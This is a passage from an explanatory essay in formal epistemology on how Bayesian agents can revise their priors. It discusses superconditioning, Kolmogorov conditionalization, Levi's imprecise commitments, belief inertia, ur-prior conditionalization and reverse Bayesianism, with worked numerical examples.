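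The condition is necessary because conditionalizing on a proposition with probability q can't multiply any credence by more than 1/q. The sprinter's credence in winning tripled, so the larger prior can give the feeling of strength a probability of at most 1/3. With finitely many possibilities, the condition requires only that no credence rises from 0. With infinitely many, it can fail even when no credence rises from 0. Suppose an agent's credences in the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, halving each time, and an experience changes them to 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, falling by a third each time. The ratio of new credence to old grows without limit, so no larger prior could produce the change.

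Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends the result from a single change to all the changes that an agent might undergo. The extended condition is a form of the reflection principle, which requires an agent's present credence to be the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how probable it considers each of them. If P1, P2 and so on are the credence functions it might adopt, and Ai is the proposition that it will adopt Pi, the principle requires that

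P(H) = P(A1) × P1(H) + P(A2) × P2(H) + ...

Huttegger's generalized version requires only that the prior be some weighted average of the possible posteriors, so the agent doesn't need opinions about its own future credences. He proves that this principle holds if and only if every possible change can result from conditionalizing the same larger prior on one of several mutually exclusive propositions.

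For example, suppose the guest's glimpse could only have moved her credence in green to 0.7 or 0.4. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, these average to her prior credence of 0.5. With the same weights, her corresponding credences that the jacket is her sister's, 0.69 and 0.48, average to her prior credence of 0.55. A larger prior can therefore represent her glimpses as evidence. But if the only possible results had been 0.7 and 0.6, no weights would have given an average of 0.5. She would have become more confident in green whatever she saw, and Huttegger takes this kind of failure as a sign that the change did not come from learning.

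Meeting the condition doesn't show that a change was reasonable. Huttegger discusses an agent that will adopt one of two credence functions, each of which assigns a credence of 0.9 to the agent having adopted the other. These posteriors are clearly flawed, but if the agent's prior is an average of them, a larger prior can still represent the change as conditionalization.

### Whether the larger prior restores the determination thesis

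The redescription shows that some prior, together with some proposition, would have led to the sprinter's new credence. But the determination thesis is about the prior he actually had, and we built the larger prior afterward, using his new credence.

The larger prior isn't unique, either. We could have given the feeling of strength a probability of 1/3 and put all of his chance of winning in that column. Under both priors, he should move to 0.75 when he feels strong, so his actual change of mind gives us no way to choose between them. If he had not felt strong, the prior in the table would have taken him to 0.125 and the other to 0.

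The redescription is also available for changes that don't look like responses to evidence. The doctor in the earlier example learned nothing new, but decided that she should have started with a higher credence in illness and moved from 0.45 to 0.90. Her credence doubled, so we could invent a proposition to which a larger prior assigns 1/2 and represent her as having learned it. If this were enough to satisfy the determination thesis, the thesis would have almost no content, because no change of standards that only redistributed credence among finitely many possibilities, without raising any of them from 0, could count against it.

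Dietrich and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that agents usually have the larger prior beforehand. To represent a series of changes this way, the sprinter would need credences in every combination of experiences he might have, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of changes. He may also never have had such a feeling before, so that he couldn't have imagined it, let alone assigned it a probability. They add that the two descriptions imply different behaviour. For instance, a sprinter who had the larger prior would have been willing to bet beforehand on whether he would feel strong.

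In some cases the larger prior could be real. Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton whose credences seem to its engineer to shift without corresponding evidence. But in its machine language, which the engineer can't read, it conditionalizes on detailed propositions. The determination thesis would then be true of the machine-language prior, even though it appeared to fail at the level the engineer could observe. Huttegger adds that people who can't put a perceptual experience into words may loosely resemble the automaton, since suitable propositions might exist subconsciously. Whether they do is a psychological question that can't be determined from a mathematical representation.

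Huttegger also considers views like Hedden's, on which one underlying prior and a person's present evidence fix her credences. If she loses Monday's evidence, she could be certain of something on Monday and of its opposite on Tuesday. But no bet can look favourable on every credence function she might have on Monday and unfavourable on every one she might have on Tuesday. So a shared prior imposes some consistency over time, though not much.

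### Losing a certainty

Conditionalization makes learned propositions permanently certain, which is a problem if the agent learned something false. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, addresses this with Andrei Kolmogorov's more general theory of conditional probability. The usual formula for P(H | E) is undefined when P(E) is 0, but scientists often need a value in such cases. An astronomer who learns an asteroid's exact velocity may have given that value a credence of 0 beforehand, because infinitely many others were possible. Kolmogorov's theory treats such a proposition as one member of a family, such as all the possible velocities, and requires the credences conditional on the family's members to average to the agent's unconditional credences. Rescorla calls updating on these conditional credences Kolmogorov conditionalization.

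His main example is John, who is waiting for the result of a test for a rare disease. John's initial credence that he has the disease is 0.025, and the test is right 95% of the time whether he has it or not. He reads the report, becomes certain that the result was positive, and raises his credence that he has the disease to about 0.33. Then he reads it again and sees that the result was negative. He can't update on this by ordinary conditionalization, because he now gives a negative result a credence of 0. But if he still has his original conditional credences, he can adopt the one for having the disease given a negative result, which is about 0.001. He also loses his certainty that the result was positive.

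John's unconditional credences after the first reading don't determine what he should do after the second, since they are equally compatible with moving to 0.5 or even 1. Rescorla therefore treats conditional credences as a separate part of an agent's state of mind and adds a version of Rigidity that requires John to keep his initial conditional credences.

John's initial credences and initial conditional credences are now both fixed at the start. In his case the ordinary formula derives the conditional credences from the unconditional ones, since both results were initially possible. For quantities with a continuous range of values, unconditional credences do not determine all the conditional ones. The prior does not supply John's new certainties, which may be false, and a later certainty can replace an earlier one. If he had read the report correctly the first time and then misread it,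 he would have become certain of the same two propositions but finished at 0.33. So a list of the propositions an agent has learned doesn't determine its credences unless we also know which ones it still accepts.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) consider agents that can't respond with perfect reliability to any fact about the world. In one of their cases, a woman in a café is waiting for an old friend. She thinks the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a stranger who looks similar. If it is the friend, she will certainly recognise her. If it is the stranger, there is a one in two chance that she will mistake the stranger for the friend, and she won't be able to tell if she does.

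She might plan to become certain if it is the friend and to stay at 0.5 if it is the stranger. But when the stranger comes in, half the time she will carry out the wrong part of the plan and become certain that it is the friend. Her expected inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score for her credence that it is the friend, is about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 she would expect if she always stayed at 0.5.

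Isaacs and Russell show that she should instead plan to have a credence of 2/3 that it is her friend if it is the friend, and 0 if it is the stranger. When she responds as if she saw her friend, it will be her friend two thirds of the time, and she will respond the other way only when it is the stranger. This plan has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.17. If her friend walks in, her credence will rise from 0.5 to 2/3 without her becoming certain of anything new.

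The woman's prior determines more of her new credence than the guest's prior did under Jeffrey's rule. Her credences about her own mistakes determine the figure of 2/3, and only her actual response comes from outside. The possible results also satisfy Huttegger's condition, since 2/3 and 0 average to 1/2 with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Her update therefore resembles conditionalizing on a proposition about her own response, but Isaacs and Russell answer that she needn't have any opinion about such a proposition, which can be just a device for calculating the best plan.

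In another of their cases, the prior doesn't determine the best plan. A person can only ever have credences of 0, 0.5 or 1 about whether her brother will get into music school. If he wins a competition, his chance of admission will be 90%. She should then be certain that he will get in if she uses the Brier score, because certainty has an expected inaccuracy of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. She should stay at 0.5 if she uses the logarithmic score, because it gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood. The best plan therefore depends on which measure of accuracy she cares about.

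In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz objects that we should distinguish this case from ones like the café. He grants that having imperfect senses is not irrational, but argues that if the evidence supports a credence of 0.9, then 0.9 is the right credence even for someone who can't hold it. He also doubts that every way of updating open to an imperfect agent amounts to planning to follow some rule. If some don't, the proofs identify the best option only among those that do.

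### Changing credences by thinking

All of these agents respond to something that happens to them, but people also change their minds just by thinking. Suppose someone wonders whether 8,633 is prime. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime, so she starts with a credence of 0.11. She checks that it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and since about half of the numbers that pass this test are prime, she raises her credence to 0.48. Then she finds that it is 89 × 97, and her credence falls to 0. The probability axioms, as Bayesians usually apply them, require her to give every mathematical truth a credence of 1, so a coherent prior would have given a credence of 0 to the number's being prime from the start, and conditionalization can't describe how her credence changed.

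Demski uses examples of this kind to motivate radical probabilism, Jeffrey's name for his general outlook. A radical probabilist has coherent credences at each time but may change them without learning a proposition or following a rule. The Dutch book arguments showed that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from such a change only if he knows about it in advance. An agent that knows how it will respond to an experience must still obey Rigidity, but thinking for longer often leads to conclusions nobody could have predicted.

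Constraints still apply to a whole series of changes. An agent's present credence must equal the average of the credences it expects to have later, which is again a form of the reflection principle. Its credences must also settle down eventually. If its credence in a proposition kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a bookmaker could keep buying a one-dollar ticket on the proposition from the agent for 40 cents and selling it back for 60. A conditionalizing agent can violate this requirement, as did the earlier agent that was sure a fair coin was biased and kept changing its mind about the direction of the bias.

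An agent needn't trust every change in its credences. It would have no reason, for example, to accept opinions scrambled by a drug. It trusts the opinions it would reach by continuing to reason well, although Demski acknowledges that people can't specify exactly what reasoning well involves. Jeffrey's account also leaves the source of the changes unclear.

Logical induction, an algorithm Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns credences to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It treats the credences as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. At any given time, its credences obey the probability axioms only approximately.

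The algorithm is deterministic, so its program and the sequence of proved theorems it receives fix all its credences. But we can't recover the later credences by conditionalizing the first ones on those theorems. The agent starts with a procedure for forming credences, and it has to run the procedure to find out what they will be. Demski says that on this view an agent can in effect decide to have a different prior by updating as though it had exchanged one prior for another.

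An agent that uses logical induction can also correct the way it forms its opinions. Suppose events to which an agent gives a credence of 0.8 keep happening 90% of the time. A conditionalizing agent will adjust only if its prior already allowed for this pattern. A logical inductor will eventually raise such credences even if none of its hypotheses explains the pattern, because otherwise a bookmaker could keep making money from it. It then has grounds to judge that its earlier credences were too low for the information it had, which is close to regret of standards.

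## Treating the prior as a standard that can be revised

A logical inductor can find fault with its earlier credences because it doesn't conditionalize. Levi allows for such regret while keeping conditionalization as a rule about how an agent's opinions should fit together at one time. He denies that the agent must keep the same evidential standards over time. An agent can therefore rationally give up its prior, although Levi thinks it can't fairly do so by moving directly from one precise prior to another.

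### Full belief and confirmational commitment

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, formalizes the two things that determine an agent's credences. The state of full belief, K, contains everything the agent takes as settled, and whatever is consistent with K is a serious possibility for the agent. The confirmational commitment, C, is a function that assigns credences to every state of full belief the agent might come to have. The agent's credences at any time are C(K).

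The doctor's state of full belief, K, includes the test's error rates and the results so far. Her commitment, C, covers every series of results she might receive. A new result changes only K, while deciding that she should have begun at 0.10 changes only C. If she recorded only her credences, the record would not show which kind of change had moved them from 0.45 to 0.90. Levi separates the two so that he can study each on its own.

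Full belief is not the same as a credence of 1. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the game ends with probability 1, but it might still go on forever. Levi also holds that full beliefs are true or false, while commitments are neither.

Carnap had a similar function in mind, but he thought of it as a permanent disposition, whereas Levi treats it as a commitment that an agent may fail to live up to. A doctor who gets her arithmetic wrong still has her commitment, and she ought to do better if she can. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, suggests therapy, retraining and prosthetic devices for such failures.

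### Two kinds of conditionalization

Confirmational conditionalization constrains a single commitment. If e is consistent with K, the credences that C assigns to K with e added must equal those obtained by conditionalizing C(K) on e. A doctor who accepts the test's error rates can have a commitment that gives 0.01 before any results and 0.45 after two positive ones, or one that gives 0.10 and 0.90, but not one that gives 0.01 and 0.90.

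Levi defends this constraint by comparing two bets. The doctor can bet that the patient is ill, with the bet called off if the test is negative. Or she can suppose that the test is positive, so that a negative result is no longer a serious possibility, and consider an ordinary bet on illness. In the first case, a negative result leaves her equally well off whether she bets or not, so it shouldn't affect her choice, and she should choose the same way in both cases. Both choices concern her attitudes now, before any result comes in.

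Levi calls the ordinary rule for updating over time temporal credal conditionalization. It follows from confirmational conditionalization only if the agent has the same commitment at both times. Suppose that on Monday she has the commitment that starts at 0.01, and one positive result has raised her credence to 0.083. On Tuesday she adopts the commitment that starts at 0.10, and a second positive result arrives. Her credence is now 0.90, but the temporal rule would have taken her to 0.45. She has broken that rule even though each commitment satisfies confirmational conditionalization.

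Levi denies that rationality requires the temporal rule. He adds that if it were the only rule for changing one's mind, nobody could ever give up a full belief. When the laboratory admits that it mixed up the second sample, the doctor has to remove that result from K. If she keeps her commitment, her credence goes back to what it was before the result.

### The case for regret

Levi mainly criticizes subjectivists who think each agent must keep its own commitment permanently. On their view, the doctor who began at 0.01 and her colleague who began at 0.10 are both rational, and each can see that the other is, yet it would be irrational for either to switch. Since rationality didn't require the doctor to start at 0.01, it is hard to see why it should require her to stay there.

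Levi doesn't want agents to change their commitments on a whim. His principle is "where it doesn't itch don't scratch", so an agent needs no justification for keeping a commitment until it has a reason to doubt it. The difficulty is how the agent should respond once it has such a reason.

He answers by analogy with full belief. Suppose the doctor is certain that a patient has never had penicillin, and a nurse has good grounds for disagreeing. If the doctor relies on her certainty when she considers the nurse's grounds, she will dismiss them. If she adopts the nurse's opinion, she takes for granted that the nurse is right. To be fair to both sides, she has to suspend judgement and then look into the question.

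According to Levi, a precise credence is just as opinionated as a full belief. The doctor's credence of 0.45 excludes 0.90, and vice versa. If she judges the rival prior by her own, she will find that it makes people overconfident, and if she judges hers by the rival, that it makes them too cautious. Moving directly from one to the other therefore begs the question. She first needs a state of opinion that excludes neither, so her credences must be indeterminate for a time. A strict Bayesian, who insists on precise credences, can't take this step.

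The no-regret argument makes it unclear what could persuade the doctor to open her mind. By the Brier score, she expects a credence of 0.90 to do about 0.2 worse than her own 0.45, and she expects every other precise credence to do worse too. Levi can reply that a commitment is neither true nor false, so loosening it carries no risk of error. A defender of the accuracy argument would answer that a credence can be near the truth or far from it without being true or false. That seems right, but the doctor's estimate of her own accuracy still comes from the credences in dispute, so it shouldn't settle whether she may suspend them.

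### Two priors and the set between them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a set of probability functions as a "credal committee", with each function representing one member's opinions. Every member conditionalizes on new evidence. If the doctor takes her own prior and her colleague's as the ends of a range, her committee's credences in illness start between 0.01 and 0.10, widen to between 0.45 and 0.90 after two positive results, and narrow to between 0.985 and 0.999 after four.

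If she comes to doubt her prior after two positive results, she moves from a credence of 0.45 to the whole range. Suppose treatment is better than waiting whenever the credence in illness is above 0.5. Some members of the committee then favour treatment and others favour waiting. Levi calls an option "E-admissible" if it has the highest expected value according to at least one member, so both options are E-admissible. After a third positive result, the lowest credence is 0.88, so every member favours treatment and only treatment is E-admissible.

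The doctor now knows what to do, but she still doesn't know which prior was better. The odds on illness at the top of the range remain eleven times the odds at the bottom, however many tests she runs. If she found records showing that one in ten such patients has the disease, she would have new evidence about the patient, and she could update on it by ordinary conditionalization without having to conclude that her standards had been wrong.

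Levi also requires that the set contain every weighted average of its members, but averaging may not preserve independence. Suppose one member gives each of two events a credence of 0.2, another gives each 0.8, and the events are independent under both. An equal mixture gives each event 0.5 and both together 0.34, when independence would require 0.25. So the set must also contain members under which the events are correlated. The psychologist Duncan Luce raised this kind of objection in the 1970s. Levi still defends the requirement, but his case for regret needs only that a set may have more than one member.

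### Belief inertia

The doctor's range narrows because its two ends are fairly close together and everyone agrees about the test. A wider set may never narrow, a problem that philosophers call belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates it with Joyce's example of an agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias and therefore admits every prior over the possible biases. After seeing 1,000 flips, 500 of them heads, the agent ought to become confident that the coin is close to fair, but its credence that the next flip will be heads still ranges from 0 to 1.

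To see why, consider priors that treat the coin as if the agent had already seen a heads and b tails. (Statisticians call these beta distributions.) After h heads in n flips, the credence that the next flip will be heads is

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

| a | b | Credence in heads at first | After 500 heads in 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.504 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.864 |
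| 900,000 | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.8996 |

Each of these priors will get close to the right answer after enough flips. But the set has no limit on how slowly a prior can change, so after any number of flips, some priors will have hardly moved.

Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how the flips should change her opinion. He mentions a way out but doesn't endorse it. The agent could drop every prior that rules out some range of biases, and every prior whose initial credence in heads lies outside certain limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. However the flips land, for every value between the limits, some remaining prior will arrive at exactly that value. For example, the prior with a = 8,850 and b = 1,150 starts at 0.885 and is at 0.85 after the 1,000 flips.

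Vallinder argues that the problem affects nearly every proposition if we use sets of priors because opinions should never go beyond the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, hardly any prior can be ruled out, so the initial set must include almost all of them. The agent's credence in almost any proposition then stays spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically settles the matter. Someone who has seen a million black ravens could not be confident that the next one will be black.

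An agent can exclude stubborn priors by limiting the sum of a and b. If the sum is at most 100, the initial credences still cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, but after the 1,000 flips they lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. However, the agent has no evidence for choosing 100 instead of 1,000. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio instead, allowing only priors for which a is at most m times b and b is at most m times a, for some number m. He says that learning would then be possible, but this only keeps the initial credence in heads between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1), and his own theorem shows that such limits are not enough. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

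Another proposal is to discard any member of the set that gave the evidence too low a probability. The result then depends on whether the agent learns the evidence all at once or in pieces. Suppose the threshold is 1% and ten coin flips produce a sequence with five heads. None of the beta priors gives that exact sequence a probability above 1 in 1,024, so an agent who learns the whole sequence at once has to discard them all. If the agent learns the results one at a time, a prior concentrated near a 50% chance of heads gives each result a probability of about 50%, so the agent keeps it.

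Some philosophers keep all the credence functions in the set but give them weights, which change with the evidence. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, instead proposes applying norms to the set as a whole rather than to each member. Vallinder considers extra structure such as weights promising. He also thinks an agent could choose which set to start with. But an imprecise Bayesian who accepts this can no longer object that precise Bayesians choose their priors arbitrarily.

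Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, finds a further difficulty. If beliefs can be inert, an agent's opinions may depend on whether it thought of a new possibility before or after receiving the evidence.

Levi is in a better position than Joyce because he doesn't require the set to contain everything that the evidence permits. The doctor's set has to include only the priors in dispute. But Levi's wish to avoid begging questions still favours wider sets. If another colleague argues for a prior of one in a billion, the doctor must either include it or explain why she needn't take it seriously. If she includes it, four positive results would still leave the bottom of the range at or below one in a hundred thousand.

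### Narrowing a set before an experiment

Levi accepts that experiments are useless to an agent who permits every prior, because such an agent would reject a hypothesis only if a result logically ruled it out. He therefore proposes that agents narrow their sets of permitted priors before collecting data, in a way that doesn't favour any answer.

The proposal uses a rule for rejecting hypotheses. The agent assigns each hypothesis h a number M(h), which measures how valuable it would be to rule h out, and these numbers add up to 1. The agent also chooses a degree of boldness, q, between 0 and 1. It rejects h if its credence in h is less than q × M(h). If it has a set of credence functions, it rejects h only if every function in the set puts h below that threshold. Before the experiment, it should keep exactly those priors under which it would not reject any hypothesis.

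Suppose two doctors disagree about which of three diseases a patient has. They consider each disease equally worth ruling out, so M is 1/3 for each, and they choose a boldness of 0.6. They will reject a disease if its credence falls below 0.2, so they permit every prior that gives each disease at least 0.2 (and therefore at most 0.6). A test then gives a result whose probability is 0.9 with the first disease, 0.3 with the second and 0.05 with the third. After updating on this result, their credence in the third disease is at most 0.11 under any permitted prior, so they can reject it. Their credence in the second ranges from 0.10 to 0.49, so they can't reject that one. If they had permitted every prior, some would have favoured the third disease so strongly that they couldn't have rejected it either.

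More cautious doctors would find it harder to learn from the test. With a boldness of 0.1, they would permit priors that give the third disease a probability as high as 0.93, and after the same result some of these would still give it more than 0.5. Levi says the agent can impose a lower maximum if this is a genuine problem.

Under this method, the permitted priors depend on what the doctors want to find out and how bold they are. Some people will object that this is a kind of bias. Levi replies that people can examine and criticize an explicit bias. If M is equal for all the hypotheses and q is 1, the only permitted prior is the even one that the principle of indifference recommends, but the agent can now see that this prior comes from its own demands for information.

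### Six kinds of ur-prior

Levi's commitment is one version of a more general idea. Meacham discusses a family of such rules, which he calls Ur-Prior Conditionalization. If up is the agent's ur-prior and E is its current evidence, its credence in any proposition H should be up(H | E). In effect, the agent starts again from the ur-prior each time, using only the evidence it still has. If someone learns that a fair coin landed heads and then forgets, her credence in heads can go back to 0.5, whereas ordinary conditionalization would require her to stay certain.

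An ur-prior may be the agent's initial credences. It may instead be the agent's evidential standards, which are part of its present state of mind and can change, or any function that fits the agent's credences and evidence at all times, even one the agent has never had in mind. Each of these has a bare form, which adds no norms, and a loaded form, which requires the ur-prior to satisfy norms such as the Principal Principle. If an agent's initial credences or evidential standards violate those norms, under the loaded form it must use the closest function that satisfies them.

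Meacham tests these versions on several problems for conditionalization, including the scientist who comes to care more about simplicity. Another is an updating error, like the one that left the farmer at 0.6 instead of 0.8 after her positive survey. If a second, independent survey is also positive, conditionalizing her mistaken credence on it gives 0.93, while conditionalizing her original prior on both surveys gives 0.97. Meacham thinks an updating rule should require the 0.97. A third is an agent who has violated a further norm, such as someone whose credence in heads is 0.7 for a coin she knows to be fair.

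| Version of the ur-prior | Scientist can shift | Farmer can correct her error | 0.7 for a fair coin can be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial credences, bare | No | Yes | No |
| Initial credences, loaded | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any function that fits, bare | No | No | No |
| Any function that fits, loaded | No | No | No |
| Evidential standards, bare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidential standards, loaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

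Only the versions based on evidential standards allow the scientist to change her mind, and to change it back if she later comes to value simplicity less. An agent's initial credences are a fact about its past, so they can't change, and a function that has to fit the agent's credences at all times can't change either. Such a function also can't help the farmer, because once her credences at two times fail to fit any single function, nothing she does later will make them fit.

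Meacham considers the loaded version of evidential standards the most promising. One difficulty is that two acceptable functions may be equally close to an agent's flawed standards. If the agent can use either at any time, it may switch between them without new evidence. If it must use the same one throughout its life, then after a single slip it can never again comply with the rule. The remaining option is that one of the two is privileged, but it is hard to see what would make it so.

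### Telling a revision from a mistake

Allowing standards to change also makes it harder to identify mistakes. If the farmer's credence is 0.6 but updating from her starting credence would give 0.8, she may have made a mistake or changed her standards. Which of these happened depends on what evidential standards are, and Meacham describes several possibilities.

If an agent's standards are her dispositions to form credences, the bare version of the rule is trivial, because it requires her to adopt whatever credences she is disposed to adopt. A farmer whose bad arithmetic disposes her to adopt 0.6 would then have standards that require 0.6. If her standards are instead her intentions, or her beliefs about what she should believe, she can recognise 0.6 as a mistake, because she meant to follow the calculation and still thinks its correct result is right. Levi's commitments work in the same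 way. But some agents may have no such beliefs or intentions, in which case the bare rule would not constrain them.

These differences affect whether an agent can regret its old standards. If it has beliefs about how it should respond to evidence, it can decide that those beliefs were wrong. An agent whose standards are just its dispositions can also change them, but the old ones did not fall short of anything it accepted.

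### What could count as a reason

New evidence about the patient can't by itself be the doctor's reason for changing her standards, because her standards already determine how she should respond to it. She needs another reason, which may come from discovering that her prior breaks a norm she accepts or from an argument that changes her mind about the value of simplicity. Thinking of a new theory or learning where her prior came from may also give her a reason.

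Levi describes two kinds of occasion for revising a prior. The first arises when an agent wants to investigate a question with someone who has a different commitment, because they then need a shared starting point that excludes neither person's priors. This depends on the agent's wanting to cooperate, so a dogmatic doctor who never takes her colleagues seriously may never have occasion to loosen her prior. The second arises when an agent's credences are too indeterminate for an experiment to be useful, which gives it a reason to narrow them. Levi calls his proposals fragments of an account.

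Levi insists that a reason be something the agent can examine, so he objects to Jeffrey's rule, which he interprets as a change of commitment caused by sensory stimulation. The agent can't assess such a change unless it can say what about the experience changed its credences, and if it can say that, it may be able to add the information to its full beliefs and conditionalize.

### Whether a rule for change would be a higher prior

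If there are good and bad reasons for changing standards, we would naturally look for a rule that separates them. But that rule might just be a higher-level prior, and the agent would then be as stuck with it as with the first.

For example, the doctor might plan to begin at 0.01 and switch to the commitment that begins at 0.10 if the first two results are positive. Her plan and the evidence then determine all her later credences. But the plan doesn't conditionalize, since it gives 0.083 after one positive result and 0.90 after two. A bookmaker who knew the plan could guarantee himself a profit, and some other combination of a prior and a plan would be more accurate whatever happened. If she changes the plan so that it conditionalizes, she has a single fixed prior again.

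She could instead be uncertain about which prior is the right starting point. Suppose she gives each of the two priors a credence of 1/2 of being right. Her overall credence in illness is then 0.055. Two positive results are five times as probable on the second prior as on the first, so conditionalization raises her credence in the second to 5/6, and her credence in illness becomes 0.825. She can now say that 0.01 was probably the wrong place to start. But the even split is itself a higher-order prior, and the no-regret argument applies to it. If she became uncertain about the split as well, she would need a prior over splits, and so on.

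Meacham suggests instead that when agents are unsure what they should believe, their standards should give, for any evidence, the average of the credences they think might be right, weighted by how likely they think each is to be right. If the doctor's weights stay even, this gives 0.675 after two positive results. But no single function can give 0.055 before the results, 0.675 afterwards, and the averaged credences in the results themselves. So the suggestion can hold for all evidence only if the patient's test results can change the weights, and it is odd to think that one patient's blood test could show which standards of reasoning are correct. Levi avoids the problem because he thinks commitments are neither true nor false, so on his view the doctor has no credences about which of them is right and just has the range from 0.45 to 0.90.

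Levi also denies that a general rule exists. Changing a commitment is often a decision that an agent makes in light of its goals and the problem it faces, and he doubts that even a few programs could cover all such decisions. This stops the regress but makes it harder to say when a change is legitimate. Meacham considers the more permissive answer that no norms govern changes of standards. On that view, Hedden's Fickle Frank could change his mind about quantum mechanics three times in a day and be rational, as long as his standards really changed each time. The worry also disappears if each body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational, because standards should then change only to correct a mistake. But then the scientist was wrong either before or after she changed her mind about simplicity.

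The regress is most serious if the agent already has a rule for every reason it might come across. That seems unlikely for people, who are often moved by arguments and criticisms they had never imagined. Looking back over the doctor's career, we could construct a function from everything she heard to every standard she adopted, much as we could construct a larger prior for the sprinter after his credence had changed. But she didn't have that function when she started, so it doesn't show that her later standards were already settled.

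## New hypotheses and failed models

The most common reason for revising a prior is probably that it left out a possibility. Scientists think of new theories, and everyone is sometimes surprised by something that had never occurred to them. Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to conceive of a new possibility. The determination thesis doesn't cover such cases, because the initial prior contains no credence at all in the new possibility.

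### A theory that was not on the list

In an example from Meacham, a scientist has credence 0.4 in theory T and 0.6 in a rival theory U. She then hears of a third theory, V, which is incompatible with both, and finds it attractive. Her credences in T and U add up to 1, and conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so her credence in V would stay at 0 even if V predicted every later result correctly and the other two did badly.

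Having no credence in V is different from having a credence of 0 in it. Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives a possibility a credence of 0 is certain that it is false and would bet everything she owns against it. If she has never thought of the possibility, she has no opinion about either it or its negation.

One defence of conditionalization is that it describes an ideal agent, who would have thought of every theory in advance. The scientist's ignorance of V is then a mistake, and she still needs a rule for correcting it. Meacham points out that many people also want to say she did nothing wrong at any stage, which this defence denies. He mentions that, to allow for this, she could add a second rule, alongside conditionalization, for when her range of possibilities expands, or she could treat the discovery of V as changing her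 ur-prior.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed the best-known candidate for a second rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility lowers its credences in the old ones proportionally, so the ratios between them stay the same. The agent's credences in T and U were in the ratio 2:3, so they must still be in that ratio after it assigns some credence to V.

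| Credence the scientist gives V | T | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

This is the reverse of conditionalization. If the scientist later learns that V is false, conditionalizing on that returns her credences to 0.4 and 0.6, whichever row of the table she starts from.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that if two options have the same result in all the new possibilities, the agent should rank them as it did before. Before she heard of V, the scientist would have been indifferent between three tickets that each pay $1 if T is true and two that each pay $1 if U is true, since both sets were worth $1.20 to her. Neither set pays anything if V is true. If discovering V gives her no reason to prefer either set, her credences in T and U must still be in the ratio 2:3.

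The rule also applies to possibilities that an agent had conceived of but considered impossible. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. Both the bowls and the disease were familiar, but nobody thought the one could lead to the other. Conditionalization can't raise the credence in such a link from 0, but the reverse rule can. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which a discovery can also rule out old possibilities.

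The rule does not determine which row of the table the scientist should choose. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, because it doesn't specify which prior an agent should start with. The comparison is fair, but it is a problem for the determination thesis, because an agent that discovers ten theories in its lifetime makes ten such choices, and its final credences depend on all of them as well as on its initial prior and its evidence.

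A scientist who follows the rule can think that 0.4 and 0.6 were both too high for the evidence she had. To that extent she has regret of standards, though she doesn't have to blame herself. But she can't conclude that she was wrong about how T compares with U.

### When the ratios should change

Schipper asks why an agent should keep its old relative probabilities after learning that its list of possibilities was incomplete. He thinks reverse Bayesianism suits minor discoveries better than ones that transform a person's outlook, and he shows that a small doubt about the prior can make the rule fail.

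Suppose a woman is 90% confident in a prior that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 1/2, and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3. She uses whichever prior she thinks most probable, so her credence in rain is 1/2. Then she hears of ball lightning for the first time. She must extend each prior to cover it, and she can do this in many ways that preserve the ratios among the prior's old probabilities. If she divides her 90% equally among ten extensions of the first prior, each gets 9%. If she considers only one extension of the second, it keeps its 10% and is now the most probable. Her credence in rain jumps to 2/3, although she has learned nothing about rain. The jump depends on her using only the most probable prior. If she averaged them all, weighted by her confidence in each, her credence in rain would be about 0.517 both before and after.

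Pettigrew rejects reverse Bayesianism in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* because an agent sometimes has good reason to change the ratios between their old credences. In one example, from Anna Mahtani, you are staying at your friend Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is a tenant, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep all the old ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so your credence that the singer is the other tenant must be zero.

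Karni and Vierø's own version is more careful, because it preserves the ratios of credences only among the most specific possibilities the agent had distinguished. But the result depends on how we describe those possibilities, even when what you heard through the bathroom door is the same. If you had been thinking about the landlord and Bob, your credences in them should stay equal, and the credence you give the other tenant comes from both. If you had been thinking only about a landlord and a tenant, your credences in those should stay equal, and Bob and the other tenant share the tenant's half.

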